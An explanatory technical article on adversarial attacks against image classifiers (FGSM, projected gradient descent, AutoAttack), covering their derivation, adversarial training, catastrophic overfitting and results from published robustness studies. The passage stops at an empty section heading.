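# FGSM, projected gradient descent and AutoAttack: how they work and how they are used to move representations

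## Small input changes and the search for the worst one

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD) and AutoAttack search for small changes to an input that make a neural network give a wrong answer. They come from research on image classifiers, where people use them to measure how easily a model fails and to train models that fail less. FGSM takes one step along the sign of a gradient. PGD repeats smaller steps and keeps the result inside a fixed region around the original input. AutoAttack is an ensemble of four attacks that needs no hand-set parameters. All three address the same optimisation problem, which also arises when the goal is to move a network's internal activations instead of changing its answer.

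### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input x, such as the colour values of an image, and computes a raw score, called a logit, for each class. It predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Training also requires a single number that measures how wrong the classifier is on an input whose correct label is y. This is usually the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. The loss is about 0.1 when that probability is 0.9 and about 4.6 when it is 0.01.

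The network computes a vector of activations at each layer between the input and the logits. This vector is the input's representation at that layer. In most image classifiers, the logits are a linear function of the last representation, so two images that share it get the same logits even if they look very different.

The loss has one gradient with respect to the network's weights θ and another with respect to the input x. Training holds the data fixed and uses the first gradient to adjust each weight so that the loss falls. An attack holds the weights fixed and adjusts the input so that the loss rises, as Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018) explain in *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, the notes to an MIT lecture. The gradient with respect to the input has one entry for each colour value, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as that value increases. Backpropagation,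 the algorithm that computes the gradients for training, also computes this one efficiently.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that the model gets it wrong. The change is called the perturbation. If the original input is x and the perturbation is δ, the model receives x + δ.

The idea is older than deep learning. Two groups demonstrated it in 2004 on the linear classifiers in spam filters, according to the taxonomy of attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term "adversarial example" in 2013, when they found that a change too small for a person to notice could alter a deep image classifier's prediction. Biggio and colleagues independently developed a gradient-based attack the same year. Szegedy's group searched with a general-purpose optimiser, L-BFGS, which took too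 much computation for large-scale training on such examples to be practical. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) then proposed FGSM as a replacement that needs little computation.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its weights and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and read outputs, which may be the scores for all classes or just the winning label. FGSM, PGD and three of AutoAttack's four components are white-box attacks because they need gradients. Full access is a strong assumption, but NIST defends it as a way to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. NIST's taxonomy also describes a study of a commercial phishing detector whose real attackers simply cropped, masked or blurred their images.

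Attacks also differ in what counts as success. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any class other than the correct class y, so the attacker tries to raise the loss on y. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a class t that the attacker has chosen, so the attacker tries to lower the loss on t. Targeted attacks are harder because only one wrong class counts.

### The box around an input

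Without a limit on δ, the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. The usual limit is on the L-infinity norm of δ, which is the largest absolute change in any one coordinate. This norm can be at most ε, called the budget. The points within this distance of the starting point form the L-infinity ball, which is a square in two dimensions, a cube in three, and a higher-dimensional box beyond that.

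Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 coordinates. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The customary budget lets each value change by up to eight of these steps, written 8/255, which is about 0.031 when the values are scaled to run from 0 to 1. An attack may change all 3,072 values by the full amount at once. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) adopted this budget for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard of defended classifiers, along with 4/255 for the larger photographs of ImageNet.

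The main alternative limits the L2 norm, the straight-line length of δ, so the allowed set is a ball. The leaderboard's L2 limit for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. Within that limit, an attacker could change one colour value by half its range, or every value by about 0.009, a little over two steps out of 255. The L-infinity box forbids the first change but allows a much larger version of the second, since its corners lie about 1.74 from the centre in straight-line distance.

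This matters because small effects add up. Goodfellow and colleagues consider a score that is a weighted sum of n inputs, with weights of average size m. If the attacker shifts each input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score rises by ε × m × n. For a CIFAR-10 image at the usual budget, that is about 96 times the average weight size, although no colour value moves by more than about 3% of its range. Random shifts of the same size mostly cancel out, so damaging perturbations are rare among random ones and an attacker has to search for them. Trying every possibility is infeasible, because the corners of the box alone number 2^3,072.

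Goodfellow and colleagues first justified the L-infinity limit by image precision. An 8-bit image discards any difference below 1/255, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to one. That argument covers only changes smaller than a single step of 1/255, so it does not justify a limit of eight steps, or 8/255. Croce and colleagues rely on a looser argument, that the correct label should stay the same for every image within the limit.

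At 8/255, the box is a convenient and fairly good stand-in for "the same picture". In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues showed a small group of people images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best model. They estimate that for roughly 10% of attacked images, the original label no longer fits even to a human eye. With an ε above 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into a uniform grey, as Mądry, Makelov and colleagues point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). The box also leaves out harmless changes such as a slight rotation, which moves many colour values a long way. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) acknowledges that no distance measure matches human perception perfectly.

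### One problem in three parts

With these pieces in place, the common problem is short:

maximise J(x + δ) over δ,

subject to |δᵢ| ≤ ε and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every coordinate i.

J is the objective, a single number that the attacker computes from the model. For an untargeted attack on a classifier, it is typically the cross-entropy loss on the correct label. The first condition keeps δ within the budget, and the second keeps the result a valid image. Both apply to one coordinate at a time, so they give each colour value its own interval. For example, when ε is 0.031, a value of 0.01 may fall to 0 or rise to about 0.041. If a search step goes outside the resulting box, clipping each value to its interval gives the nearest allowed point. This is called projection, and for a box it takes almost no computation.

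The problem has three parts: the objective, the allowed set and the search rule, which is the procedure for getting from x to a good δ. FGSM and PGD can share the first two and differ only in the third. Much of the interest in these methods beyond classification comes from being able to change the objective without changing the other parts. For a gradient search, the objective must be computable and differentiable, but it doesn't have to involve a label. It can be the distance between the representations of x + δ and x, or the closeness of the representation of x + δ to another one that the attacker has chosen, which is the counterpart of a targeted attack.

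A representation can also define the allowed set, instead of being the thing to be moved as in the earlier example. As an alternative to the box, Mądry and colleagues list in their lecture notes the set of images that produce similar activations in a hidden layer of VGG, an image network.

Some attacks instead look for the smallest δ that changes the prediction. Szegedy and colleagues did this in 2013, and one component of AutoAttack does it today. If the smallest such δ fits inside the box, the attack has also succeeded by the usual standard, so both kinds of attack test whether any δ inside the box changes the prediction for a given image.

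Neither version is easy to solve exactly. For a deep network, J is an irregular function of δ with many local peaks, and climbing to one of them does not rule out a higher one elsewhere in the box.

### Robust accuracy

Croce and colleagues define robust accuracy as the fraction of inputs that a classifier gets right under every perturbation in the allowed set. For L-infinity and similar balls, computing this exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, which means nobody knows an efficient general method. People also use the name for the figure they report, which is the share of test inputs that the model still classifies correctly after a particular attack. This figure is an upper bound on the exact one, because an attack may miss a perturbation that causes an error. For a given model, a lower figure means a stronger attack.

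The bound can be loose. MeanSparse, a 2024 model on the RobustBench leaderboard, scored 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its unusual added component. A small difference between two models' scores may therefore reflect a difference in robustness, or only in how well the attack suited each model.

Even so, the differences between ordinary and defended models are far too large to be artefacts of this kind. An ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier on RobustBench gets 94.78% of unaltered test images right and 0.0% of them after the attack. The best entry in April 2026, one of the models that Bartoldson and colleagues trained, got 93.68% right before the attack and 73.71% after it. The second figure is better than it sounds if a tenth of attacked images no longer match their labels, because the highest accuracy a model should then reach is about 90%.

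### Adversarial training

The main route from 0% to such figures is adversarial training, which means training a model on inputs that an attack perturbs against it as training goes on. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, y), of [ the maximum over allowed δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

L is the loss. The inner maximisation is the attack described above, with the weights held fixed. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it uses the highest loss the attack can find near each example. In practice, each round takes a batch of images, searches for a δ that gives each one a high loss, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images, with their original labels. Each round needs new perturbations because the weights have changed and the old ones may no longer work.

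Min-max problems like this one have a long history in robust optimisation, which Mądry and colleagues trace to the statistician Abraham Wald. Danskin's theorem supports the procedure by showing that, under suitable conditions, the gradient at the worst-case input is the right gradient for the outer problem. Deep networks do not meet these conditions, and the search finds only an approximate worst case, so the justification rests partly on the observation that the adversarial loss falls during training. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) still defines adversarial examples through the same inner maximisation.

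We can picture each training image as a point with a small square around it. An ordinary classifier only has to separate the points, but a robust one has to separate whole squares, which requires a more complicated boundary. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks learned the ordinary task without trouble but, when trained against a strong attack, ended up predicting the same class for every image.

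Larger networks do manage it, but Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that a training iteration with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much computation as a regular one. Adversarially trained models also lose accuracy on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 of them with ordinary models. Against ordinary models of the same or a closely related architecture, the average loss was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with a hundred classes. About half of those comparisons use a related architecture. With exact matches only, the losses are 7.9 and 14.0 points.

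## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

With FGSM, the attacker approximates the objective J by a linear function, which is accurate close to x if J is smooth. Searching the box for the best δ is hard for J but easy for the linear function, so the attacker finds the best δ for the linear function and uses it on the real network.

### Derivation

Let g be the gradient of J with respect to the input, computed at the original input x. For a small change δ to an input with n coordinates,

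J(x + δ) ≈ J(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ.

The attacker cannot change J(x), so only the sum matters. Each term contains one coordinate of δ, and the box limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can choose the coordinates one at a time. The term gᵢδᵢ is largest when δᵢ is +ε for a positive gᵢ and −ε for a negative one, and its value is then ε|gᵢ|. Putting the coordinates together gives

δ = ε × sign(g), with a predicted gain of ε × (|g₁| + |g₂| + … + |gₙ|).

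The sum in brackets is the L1 norm of the gradient, written ‖g‖₁. The sizes of the gradient's entries affect the gain but not δ, so a colour value with a tiny gradient moves as far as one with a large gradient. Only a value whose gradient is exactly zero does not move. The result is usually a corner of the box, and the attacker then clips this result so that every colour value remains valid. For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient of the loss on the chosen class t and subtracts ε times its sign.

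The attack takes one forward pass and one backward pass through the network. The same formula applies to any differentiable objective whose gradient at x is not zero.

### Where the step is exact

FGSM always finds the best δ if the gradient is the same everywhere in the box, as Andriushchenko and Flammarion point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020). A linear score w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ meets this condition because its gradient is the weight vector w at every point.

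Take w = (0.5, −0.2, 0.1) and ε = 0.1. The sign step is δ = (0.1, −0.1, 0.1), which raises the score by 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.08. The longest step in the direction of the gradient itself that fits in the box is (0.1, −0.04, 0.02). It raises the score by only 0.06, because it moves less than ε in two of the three coordinates.

In three dimensions, the difference and the attack's effect are both modest. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. With a mean absolute weight of 0.01 and ε = 8/255 (about 0.031), the gain in the score is 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.031, or about 0.96. If the weights all have the same size, choosing the signs at random typically changes the score by only about 0.017, up or down.

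For a linear classifier with two classes, the loss depends on only one such score, so FGSM also finds the point in the box with the highest loss. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in the MNIST dataset. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% after FGSM with ε = 0.25. With more than two classes, the loss depends on several scores with different weights. One δ usually cannot match the signs of all these weights, so FGSM only approximates the worst point, even though every score is linear.

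### The experiments of 2014

Deep networks are not linear, so it was unclear whether the step would work on them. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on the full ten-digit MNIST task, again with ε = 0.25. The error rate was 99.9% for a shallow linear classifier and 89.4% for a maxout network, a type of deep network then in common use. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 0.1, a convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

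These figures are mainly of historical interest because the networks were undefended and the budgets differ from today's. The group justified its MNIST ε of 0.25, about eight times the customary 8/255, by noting that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank paper. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 applied to preprocessed images, so it is not a tenth of the colour range.

A control experiment from the same work has held up better. It tested whether training on random noise of the same size as FGSM's changes is enough to resist the attack. The group trained one maxout network on digits with ε randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and another with noise drawn uniformly from the range −ε to ε. These networks misclassified 86.2% and 90.4% of FGSM images, about as many as a network trained without noise. A network trained on FGSM examples misclassified 17.9%. *Adversarial Machine Learning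 at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reports a similar result on ImageNet. At a budget of 8/255, a network trained on random sign patterns classified 35.0% of FGSM images correctly, slightly below the 37.9% of an ordinary network.

Random shifts mostly cancel out, so a network's training can include a lot of noise but very few examples of the harmful combination of signs.

### Are networks too linear?

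Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave almost linearly. Before 2014, people had tended to blame the networks' extreme nonlinearity. Designers choose nearly linear components because they make networks easier to train, but in a linear function of thousands of inputs, many tiny changes can add up to a large change in the output. Their main evidence was that FGSM, which assumes linearity, succeeds. They also tested a radial basis function network, which is far from linear and responds only to inputs near stored examples. Under FGSM it still had an error rate of 55.4%, but its average confidence in its mistakes was 1.2%.

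Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the assumption directly in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019). Many modern networks are piecewise linear, meaning they divide the input space into regions and compute a different linear function in each. They developed an algorithm that finds every point where a straight line through the input space crosses from one region to another. They then drew one line from an image to its FGSM version and another from the image to a copy with a random perturbation of the same size.

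The lines crossed many regions, although an image and its FGSM version would share one if the linear explanation held strictly. The FGSM lines tended to cross more regions than the random ones. In one set of comparisons on ordinarily trained networks, the median ratio of regions crossed by FGSM lines to those crossed by random lines was 1.36, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 0.99 to 1.76.

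Sotoudeh and Thakur concede that this version is stricter than the argument needs. If neighbouring regions had nearly the same slope, the plane at x would still be a good approximation. So they also compared the gradient at the image with the gradients along the way, and found an average error of more than 250%.

That is strong evidence against the picture of a flat plane around each image, but FGSM's success can still be explained. The change in J along the line depends only on the gradient's component in the direction of δ, so the other components can change completely without affecting it. One step can therefore increase J a lot even in a network that is far from linear, as long as the slope in that direction stays mostly positive.

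Another of their results is harder to reconcile with the idea that networks are *too* linear. Networks trained to resist attacks had up to five times fewer regions along the same lines, so the more robust networks were more linear. The formula for the predicted gain, ε × ‖g‖₁, suggests why. Even a network that is exactly linear near x is safe if this gain is small. A network is vulnerable when its slope adds up to a large total over thousands of coordinates, and linearity only makes that slope easy to exploit.

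### Training on FGSM examples

Adversarial training with FGSM is cheap, but it created a problem that took years to understand.

Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 network, a large image classifier, on a mixture of original and FGSM-perturbed ImageNet photographs. It classified 76.6% of the original test images correctly and 88.7% of the FGSM images at a budget of 8/255. They called this higher accuracy on attacked images label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute the gradient, and they proposed that the resulting pattern is simple enough for a network to recognise and infer the label from. The effect disappeared when they trained and tested with a one-step attack that does not use the correct label and instead targets the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability. Accuracy was then 77.3% on original images and 73.4% on attacked ones.

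*Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) casts doubt on this explanation. Its experiments produced label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels. It suggests instead that training makes the loss curve near each image, so that at some step sizes, moving along the sign of the gradient lowers the loss.

Avoiding the leak did not make the network robust. Against a repeated version of the same least-likely-class attack at 8/255, the specially trained network of Kurakin and colleagues classified 3.0% of images correctly, compared with 1.8% for an ordinary network.

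Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues explained why in *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (2017). Training against a one-step attack can reach a low loss either by making the network robust throughout the box, as intended, or by making the loss curve so sharply near the training images that the linear approximation at x is inaccurate and the attack finds only harmless perturbations. The second outcome is a case of gradient masking, in which adversarial inputs still exist but the model's gradients don't lead the attacker to them. Tramèr and colleagues compare it to reward hacking, where a system maximises its formal objective in a way its designer did not intend.

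They found clear signs of masking in the network that Kurakin's group had trained. It misclassified 26.6% of test images when the one-step perturbations were computed on the network itself, but 36.3% when they were computed on Inception v4, an ordinary network of a different design, so an attacker who could see the weights did worse than one who could not. The trained network's gradients were larger on average than those of an ordinary network, so they had not vanished, but they pointed in directions that were unhelpful to the attacker.

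### Catastrophic overfitting

For these reasons most researchers dismissed one-step training. Wong, Rice and Kolter revived it in *Fast is better than free* (2020) with a small change: they started at a random point in the box instead of at x, computed the gradient there, took one sign step and clipped the result to the box. They tested their CIFAR-10 classifiers at 8/255 with a strong form of PGD that used 50 steps and ten restarts from different points.

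| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under PGD | Training time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from x, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12.4 |
| The same, stopped early | 71.14% | 38.86% | 7.9 |
| Random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12.3 |
| Random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12.2 |
| Random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12.1 |
| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 68.8 |

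With a random start and a step of 10/255, one-step training came within five percentage points of training with seven-step PGD and took less than a fifth of the time. The two zeros in the table result from catastrophic overfitting, in which a network gains robustness for many epochs (passes through the training data) and then loses all of it within one or two. Accuracy on unaltered images does not reveal this loss. Wong and colleagues, who named the failure, recommend attacking a small batch of training images with five-step PGD at the end of each epoch and stopping when accuracy on those attacked images suddenly drops. The second row of the table comes from training stopped this way.

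Andriushchenko and Flammarion recorded one such collapse. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured gradient alignment, the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Within one epoch it fell from 0.95 to 0.05. Before the collapse, PGD never raised the average loss more than 5% higher than FGSM did, so one step was nearly as good as many. Afterwards, the gradient at an image gave almost no information about the rest of the box.

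The collapse occurs even in a network with a single layer of four filters, where it was traced to one filter, an edge detector that amplifies fine noise. Setting that filter to zero raised the alignment from 0.08 to 0.71.

### What a random start fixes

Wong and colleagues thought random starts help by making the perturbations more varied. Plain FGSM changes almost every colour value by exactly ε, so a network may learn to resist only changes of that size. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by training with ten-step PGD and then pushing every perturbation to a corner of the box, which removed the variety. Accuracy under attack was 50.64%, compared with 50.48% for ordinary PGD training.

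Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter, because some coordinates start on one side of the box and step towards the other without reaching it. With the recommended step of 10/255, the perturbation is on average about as long as a plain FGSM perturbation of 7/255, and the linear approximation at the starting point is more accurate over a shorter distance. This also explains the failure at 16/255, since a step that long takes every coordinate to the edge of the box, wherever it started. To test this, they trained using plain FGSM with a step of 7/255. Accuracy under PGD was 45.35%, almost the same as the 45.60% with random starts and well above the 36.35% with the full step. All three runs used early stopping.

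A random start therefore postpones the collapse but doesn't remove its cause. On CIFAR-10 it raised the largest budget at which one-step training worked from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was again 0%. On ImageNet at 6/255, training with random starts collapsed after three epochs while plain FGSM did not, although the two researchers did not repeat those runs with other random seeds. Their remedy, GradAlign, adds a penalty for low gradient alignment to the training loss. It prevented collapse on CIFAR-10 even at 32/255, but made training about three times slower than FGSM alone.

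### Adapting the step to the loss

More recent work aims to provide the same protection with less computation. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) identifies an early sign of the collapse, which is that a few training examples have a lower loss after the attack than before it. The 2017 work on label leaking had described the same effect.

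Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (2026) describe the bent loss more closely in the ICML paper *SORA*. They took a network that had collapsed during training at 8/255 and attacked it with FGSM at many budgets. Its accuracy dropped sharply under an attack at 2/255 but was high under a larger one at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. Kurakin and colleagues had noticed in 2016 that training with a fixed ε gives robustness only at that ε, and had recommended drawing ε at random.

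SORA chooses the step size from the curvature of the loss. Suppose that the loss along the sign direction is a parabola. Its slope at the start is ‖g‖₁. If a fraction r of that slope is left after a step of size α, the slope reaches zero, and the loss its peak, at a distance of α / (1 − r). A longer step would go past the peak and could end at a lower loss than it started from. In practice, the method replaces α in this formula with a constant and caps the result:

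largest step = min(2ε, 0.02 / (1 − r)).

If r is 1 or more, the method uses the cap. At a budget of 8/255, the cap applies when at least about 68% of the slope remains. Each colour value then moves by a random amount between zero and the largest step. Calculating r requires the gradient at the perturbed image, but training already computes nearly all of that when it updates the weights. SORA uses a running average of r from earlier batches, so it adds almost no computation.

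Teymourian and colleagues compared SORA with other one-step methods at 8/255. They measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack and kept SORA's settings the same throughout. On PathMNIST, a medical image dataset, SORA reached 35.54%. N-FGSM (a variant with stronger random noise) reached 1.90%, and plain FGSM reached 0.42%. On ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA's lead over N-FGSM was much smaller, 18.56% to 15.52%. On CIFAR-10, SORA's rule chose the largest allowed step almost throughout training, so it had little to correct.

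The researchers credit both the adaptive step and the variety from the random amounts, but their test on PathMNIST mainly supports the adaptive step. Removing it lowered accuracy under ten-step PGD from 45.56% to 17.23%, while removing the random amounts lowered accuracy only to 45.35%. This fits the earlier finding that the step's length matters far more than its randomness.

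## PGD: repeated steps kept inside the ball

FGSM takes a single step that uses the whole budget, based on the gradient at x. In a deep network, the gradient can be quite different elsewhere in the box. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a short step, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats. Each step takes as much computation as FGSM, so a 20-step attack takes about 20 times as much.

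### The algorithm

The attacker chooses a budget ε, a step size α, a number of steps T and a number of starts R. The search for each input x then runs as follows:

1. Draw every coordinate of δ at random between −ε and ε, and clip x + δ to valid colour values.
2. Compute the gradient g of the objective J at x + δ.
3. Add α × sign(g) to δ.
4. Clip every coordinate of δ to the range from −ε to ε.
5. Clip every colour value of x + δ to the range from 0 to 1.
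6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 until the search has taken T steps.
7. Go back to line 1 for a new start, until there have been R starts, and keep the δ with the highest objective.

Lines 4 and 5 together perform the projection in the method's name. The attacker is trying to increase the loss, so "ascent" would be more accurate than "descent". Mądry and colleagues use "descent" because they describe the method as descent on the negative loss.

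*An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) gives a slightly more careful version that checks the result after every step and stores the best point so far, because a later step can lead to a worse one. If the attacker only wants a wrong answer, the search can stop at the first one. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if the classifier gets it right in every run.

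Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) introduced this loop, before it was called PGD, as the basic iterative method in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*. They started at x and changed each colour value by 1 on the 0–255 scale at each iteration. The number of iterations was the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, with ε on the same scale, so ε = 8 meant ten iterations. They chose this rule so that the search could reach the edge of the box while keeping the amount of computation manageable.

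PGD adds a random start, though Morimoto, Morita and Ono (2026), in *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities*, note that people often treat the two methods as identical. Restarts are only useful with a random start, because a search that always begins at x takes the same path every time. A random start also moves the search away from x if the gradient there is zero.

### A two-variable example

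Suppose we want to maximize a + 0.5b − 2ab while keeping both variables between −1 and 1. The gradient is (1 − 2b, 0.5 − 2a). At the origin it is (1, 0.5), so FGSM increases both variables by the full budget and lands on (1, 1). The objective there is −0.5, which is lower than its starting value of 0. The linear approximation at the origin leaves out the term −2ab, which outweighs the predicted gain of 1.5.

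PGD from the same point with α = 0.25 goes as follows.

| Step | Point (a, b) | Gradient there | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 0) | (1, 0.5) | 0 |
| 1 | (0.25, 0.25) | (0.5, 0) | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0.5, 0.25) | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.375 |
| 3 | (0.75, 0) | (1, −1) | 0.75 |
| 4 | (1, −0.25) | (1.5, −1.5) | 1.375 |
| 5 | (1, −0.5) | (2, −1.5) | 1.75 |
| 6 | (1, −0.75) | (2.5, −1.5) | 2.125 |
| 7 | (1, −1) | (3, −1.5) | 2.5 |

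The first step moves in the same direction as FGSM. The gradient for *b* is then zero, so *b* stays unchanged for one step before reversing direction. From step 5 on, each step would take *a* beyond 1, so clipping brings it back to 1. The search ends at (1, −1), which has the highest value in the box, 2.5.

A search that starts at (−0.5, 0.75) ends at a corner with a lower value. The gradient at the start is (−0.5, 1.5), so a falls and b rises, and after two steps the search reaches (−1, 1), where the value is 1.5. The gradient there points out of the box, so the search stays. With very small steps, every start with b greater than a + 0.25 leads to this corner, and these starts cover about 38% of the square. Three independent starts would all miss the higher-valued corner only about 6% of the time, which is why attackers use restarts.

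### Why the steps use signs

A PGD step is an FGSM step with a smaller size, α, so the same argument for using the sign of the gradient applies as long as J is close to linear over that distance. The general rule in *Prior Convictions* (2018) is to move in the direction that locally raises the loss the most, which depends on the norm used to measure length. This direction is the sign of the gradient for the L-infinity norm and the gradient divided by its length for the L2 norm.

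Signs also make the step size easier to choose, which is the reason Mądry and colleagues give for using them. With signs, α is a distance in the input, so the attacker can set it as a fraction of ε. Raw gradients vary in size from model to model and are often tiny. When Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) left the signs out in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, they had to try step sizes from 1 to more than 30,000.

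Yang and colleagues compared steps that use the gradient's signs with steps that use the raw gradient, on a defended CIFAR-10 classifier at 8/255. After one step, accuracy was 65.51% with signs and 58.74% with raw gradients, although the sign runs started at a random point and the raw-gradient runs at x. By the fourth step signs had lowered accuracy further than raw gradients, and after seven steps accuracy was 43.19% with signs and 44.54% with raw gradients. By then, 86.9% of the colour values had reached the edge of the box with signs, compared with 59.1% with raw gradients.

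The researchers attribute part of this to clipping. When a strong gradient pushes a value far past the edge, clipping discards the excess, and a weak gradient in the other direction can then pull the value back inside. Their variant keeps an unclipped copy of δ, adds the raw gradients to it and clips only to evaluate the network. It works without signs, but its advantage over ordinary PGD is small. It lowered accuracy to 42.88%, and in 19 further comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, it tied with ordinary PGD twice and otherwise did better, by at most 1.15 percentage points.

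### Step size and number of steps

The box is 2ε wide, and a coordinate that starts near one edge may have to cross to the other, so for a search from a random start, the maximum travel distance α × T should be at least 2ε. Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks with seven steps of size 2 and ε = 8, which covers 14 of the 16 units. On MNIST they used 40 steps of size 0.01 and ε = 0.3, which covers 0.4 of the 0.6 width. However, nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1, so about half of the interval around them is outside the valid pixel range.

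More recent settings let each coordinate travel further. Antoniou, Georgiou and Potamianos (2022) report in *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* that early work on CIFAR-10 usually used a constant α of ε/4. Durgule (2026), in *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, uses the same fraction on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small clothing images, with 20 steps and three random starts. Over those 20 steps, each coordinate can travel a total of 5ε, two and a half times the width of the box.

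Long steps cross the box quickly but cannot land on a point between two steps. In the two-variable example, a search with α = 0.25 that starts at (0.2, 0.4) moves to (0.45, 0.65), then back to (0.2, 0.4), and repeats this cycle forever. With α = 0.05, it reaches (1, −1). Gowal and colleagues found that the common method of taking sign steps with a fixed α of about ε/10 was sub-optimal on every dataset and model they tested over a year. They usually begin with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step to past gradients, and cut the step size tenfold halfway through the search and again three quarters of the way through. AutoAttack adjusts the step size automatically.

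If computation is limited, more steps mean fewer restarts. Gowal and colleagues suggest tuning everything else with a single start, then using the remaining computation for restarts.

### The landscape inside the box

PGD is not guaranteed to reach a loss near the maximum in the box. To test how good its results are, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around individual MNIST and CIFAR-10 test images, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. They tested both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

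For any one image and network, the final losses were tightly concentrated, with no extreme outliers. These losses were much lower on the adversarially trained networks. Two end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box would be on average, and the angle between them was close to 90°, as it is for almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above its value at a random point.

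The box therefore seems to contain very many separate peaks of similar height. Some of the perturbations had a negative inner product with the gradient at x. FGSM could not have found these, because its perturbation has the same sign as that gradient in every coordinate.

The loss also levelled off after a few steps. Durgule observed the same on Fashion-MNIST, where the loss stopped rising before the twentieth step. However, two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves even though their robust accuracies differed substantially. A flat curve suggests that the search has settled, but it does not measure robustness. The number of steps before the first wrong answer distinguished the networks better than the loss curves did.

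### The first-order adversary conjecture

Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this landscape that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, will find significantly better maxima than PGD. They accept that isolated higher maxima may exist, but expect gradient methods to have trouble finding them. If the conjecture is right, a network that resists PGD also resists every other first-order attack. They compare this to cryptography, where a system only has to be secure against attackers with a realistic amount of computation.

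Their other evidence came from training a network against PGD and then attacking it in many ways. The MNIST network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly. These are its results under white-box attacks at ε = 0.3.

| Attack | Steps | Starts | Gradients per image | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 40 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 100 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 800 | 90.4% |
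| PGD | 100 | 20 | 2,000 | 89.3% |

None of the other attacks tested lowered accuracy below PGD's 89.3%. That comparison favors PGD, though, because the other white-box attacks had only one start and 40 steps. With the same settings, PGD lowered accuracy to 93.2%, and a targeted attack did slightly better, at 92.7%. The table also shows that one run of PGD is not enough on this network, since longer runs and more starts kept finding errors.

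*Towards Understanding the Dynamics of the First-Order Adversaries* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2020) adds some theoretical support. It proves that projected gradient ascent very probably gets close to a local maximum in a polynomial number of steps, and that the maxima are more alike when the inputs and the budget are scaled down together. But the proof assumes a wide two-layer network with random weights, an L2 ball and raw gradients, so it describes the beginning of adversarial training better than the trained networks that people attack.

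### What limited the conjecture

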